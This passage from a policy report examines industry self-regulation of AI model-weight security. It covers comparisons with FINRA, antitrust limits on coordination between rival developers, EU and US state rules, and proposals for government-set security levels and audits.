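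The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from people FINRA has punished. So if brokers wrote a rule to suit themselves, the SEC could refuse it. The Standards Authority would have no such overseer. If its founders set weight security at RAND's SL2, critics could only object publicly.

The number of members also matters. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can discipline one with little risk to its budget. Hassabis expects the AI body to need substantial funding, mostly from industry. If three founders funded it equally, a penalty that drove one out would cost the body a third of its income.

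FINRA is still a useful model because it shows that a private body can employ specialists, collect fees and inspect firms every year while a public agency has the final say. The companies' first plan, which included federal oversight, was much closer to FINRA than the one they are reportedly pursuing now.

### What rivals may agree on

The lack of a regulator also matters because of antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering justifications, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

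Sharing warnings carries relatively little antitrust risk. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and the 2015 information-sharing law explicitly protected some of them. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use a warning also serve to reduce antitrust risk.

Shared technical standards are usually lawful if they are set through a fair process and for technical reasons. The danger is that competitors use a standard to shut out a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own recruits to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be held liable under antitrust law. A security standard that only closed models could meet, for no good technical reason, would risk a similar lawsuit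 from a developer of open models.

The legally riskiest agreements concern what companies sell and when. Two rivals could each require two people to approve access to weights, but they would be in far more trouble if they agreed not to release a model before March, even if both needed the time to fix their security. In a 1978 case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

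Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories can coordinate on safety standards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According to Fladgate, he warned that people could see it as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

A public supervisor would reduce the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court protected FINRA's predecessor and its members from an antitrust suit, largely because the SEC supervised them closely. A Standards Authority without a public regulator couldn't rely on that argument. It could probably publish standards and certify auditors safely, but its most important orders, those telling members to hold back a model, would be harder to defend in court.

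### Duties that already bind developers

Europe and several American states have set rules that go further than voluntary promises. Tam's summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie, *United States*, gives the starting dates of the state rules.

| Rule | Who must do what | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the model and its infrastructure adequately; the voluntary code describes one way to do so | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
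| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | January 2027 |
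| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers covered by the law undergo a compliance audit every year | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |

The European code comes closest to specifying which attackers a company must stop. A draft from March 2025 would have required at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final text, published that July, names no RAND level. Each signatory sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. This is close to SL3 in content, but companies no longer have to meet a published list of requirements.

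Meta declined to sign the voluntary code in 2025, but the law behind it is binding, so Meta has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to change the calculation in the example even if the Commission caught the omission only one year in five.

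California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that compared only costs would pay the fine and keep the rest of the $60 million. The state laws rely more on embarrassment and the trouble of a lawsuit than on the fines.

California makes a developer's own security promises enforceable. Each developer's framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft by outsiders and insiders. The state doesn't set a required level of security, so a developer that describes SL2 and delivers it complies. A developer that promises more takes on greater legal risk, which may be part of why so many frameworks are vague.

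California's incident rule also has a gap. As passed, the law counted a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury, so a developer would not have had to report a spy who copied a model and ran it quietly. Under the EU code, signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of weights, within five days, whether or not anybody gets hurt. The European rule is better for security because other developers need the warning before the harm occurs.

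Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit every year. The first audits are more than a year away, which leaves time to decide what the auditors should look for. If they compare a company only with its own framework, they will have the same difficulty as auditors under the White House accord.

### Proposals for levels set by government

No public authority has said which of RAND's security levels each model needs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would have the government decide. The proposal is anonymous, so readers can't take its sponsor's expertise or interests into account.

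Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The government already sorts nuclear sites and dangerous germs this way. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

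Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, as they do in large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models. They would check whether each model's safeguards match its hazard level and protect it from theft. Defence suppliers that conceal serious risks would also face civil liability.

A model that helps novices with cyberattacks, for example, might fall into a level that requires SL3 security. The examiner could then ask to see the insider-threat programme and test whether the alarms work. The company would no longer choose the attacker, the standard or the inspector. Six months seems optimistic for so many agencies to agree, though, especially when RAND's experts disagreed widely about defences against states.

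California's advisers recommend that the state set baseline standards for security as well as safety, and that licensed private verifiers check whether companies meet them. The verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess companies continuously and give regulators their full findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals need new legislation, but California has already passed two laws that prepare for them. One sets up a framework for independent verifiers, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

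Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a milder draft federal bill from Anthropic. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. Only a federal judge could halt a model, at the department's request, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a threshold that none of the summer's break-ins came near.

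The draft would also have overridden some state laws. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He asked, too, for protection of model weights and for evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic already works with such evaluators. They could see far more than a visiting auditor, but working alongside a company's staff every day may make them less willing to embarrass it.

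Australia has announced the most direct security duty, a plan to require frontier companies operating there to maintain security controls at every stage of development and use. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government hasn't given a starting date or said which companies the plan would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

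### The dispute over self-regulation

People who favour self-regulation argue first that it is faster. Democratic senators set up a working group on AI in 2023, but by late November 2026 Congress had made no major push for safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The companies produced the accord within weeks of the worst disclosures. Private bodies can also change a rule as soon as attackers change their methods, whereas an outdated rule written into statute may stay in force for years.

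AI developers also employ most of the engineers who know how a weight-storage system works. Mitch and colleagues accept that industry involvement makes requirements more realistic, and that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them.

Self-regulation is slower than it first appears. Agreeing to a page of text is quick, but the Standards Authority will have taken several months to open, if it opens on schedule, and its first useful audit would come later. Expertise doesn't require self-regulation either, because a government can hire specialists or license private ones, as California proposes, and still set the standard itself.

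In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026). They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. The record supports them on enforcement, since nobody outside the companies can currently require a frontier developer in the United States to reach any particular security level.

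The other charge is that leading companies will write rules that only they can afford. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. AI Central makes a similar point about the accord, which suggests that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. If that happened, the signatories would have written the law and would already be complying with it when it took effect.

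This charge has some weight because audits and controls can take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If they cost $50 million a year, they take 0.25 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion and half from one that earns $100 million. But the same is true of government rules. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies or ask less of them, and RAND found that proportionate duties are one of the principles behind workable regimes. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies that make very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These thresholds protect small companies better than a promise to consult them, but they could also exempt a small developer whose model weights are worth stealing.

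The two charges also conflict, because a body too weak to make its members comply is too weak to drive anyone out of the market. It becomes dangerous to competitors once governments or large customers demand its certificate, but those governments and customers can then also demand open membership, published standards and a right of appeal. Lawmakers should insist on all three when they adopt an industry standard.

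Many of the companies are now asking for legislation. OpenAI, for example, wants harmonised rules on transparency and accountability. In the meantime, international pledges won't ensure compliance. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, but Google and Meta didn't, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it.

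Senate Democrats, who take the majority in January 2027, have promised comprehensive legislation, and Republican Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. The most useful provision on weight security would be fairly short. It would specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop for each class of model, and who may enter its facilities to test its defenses. Companies and their security staff could then fill in much of the technical detail, as they already do for the Frontier Model Forum.
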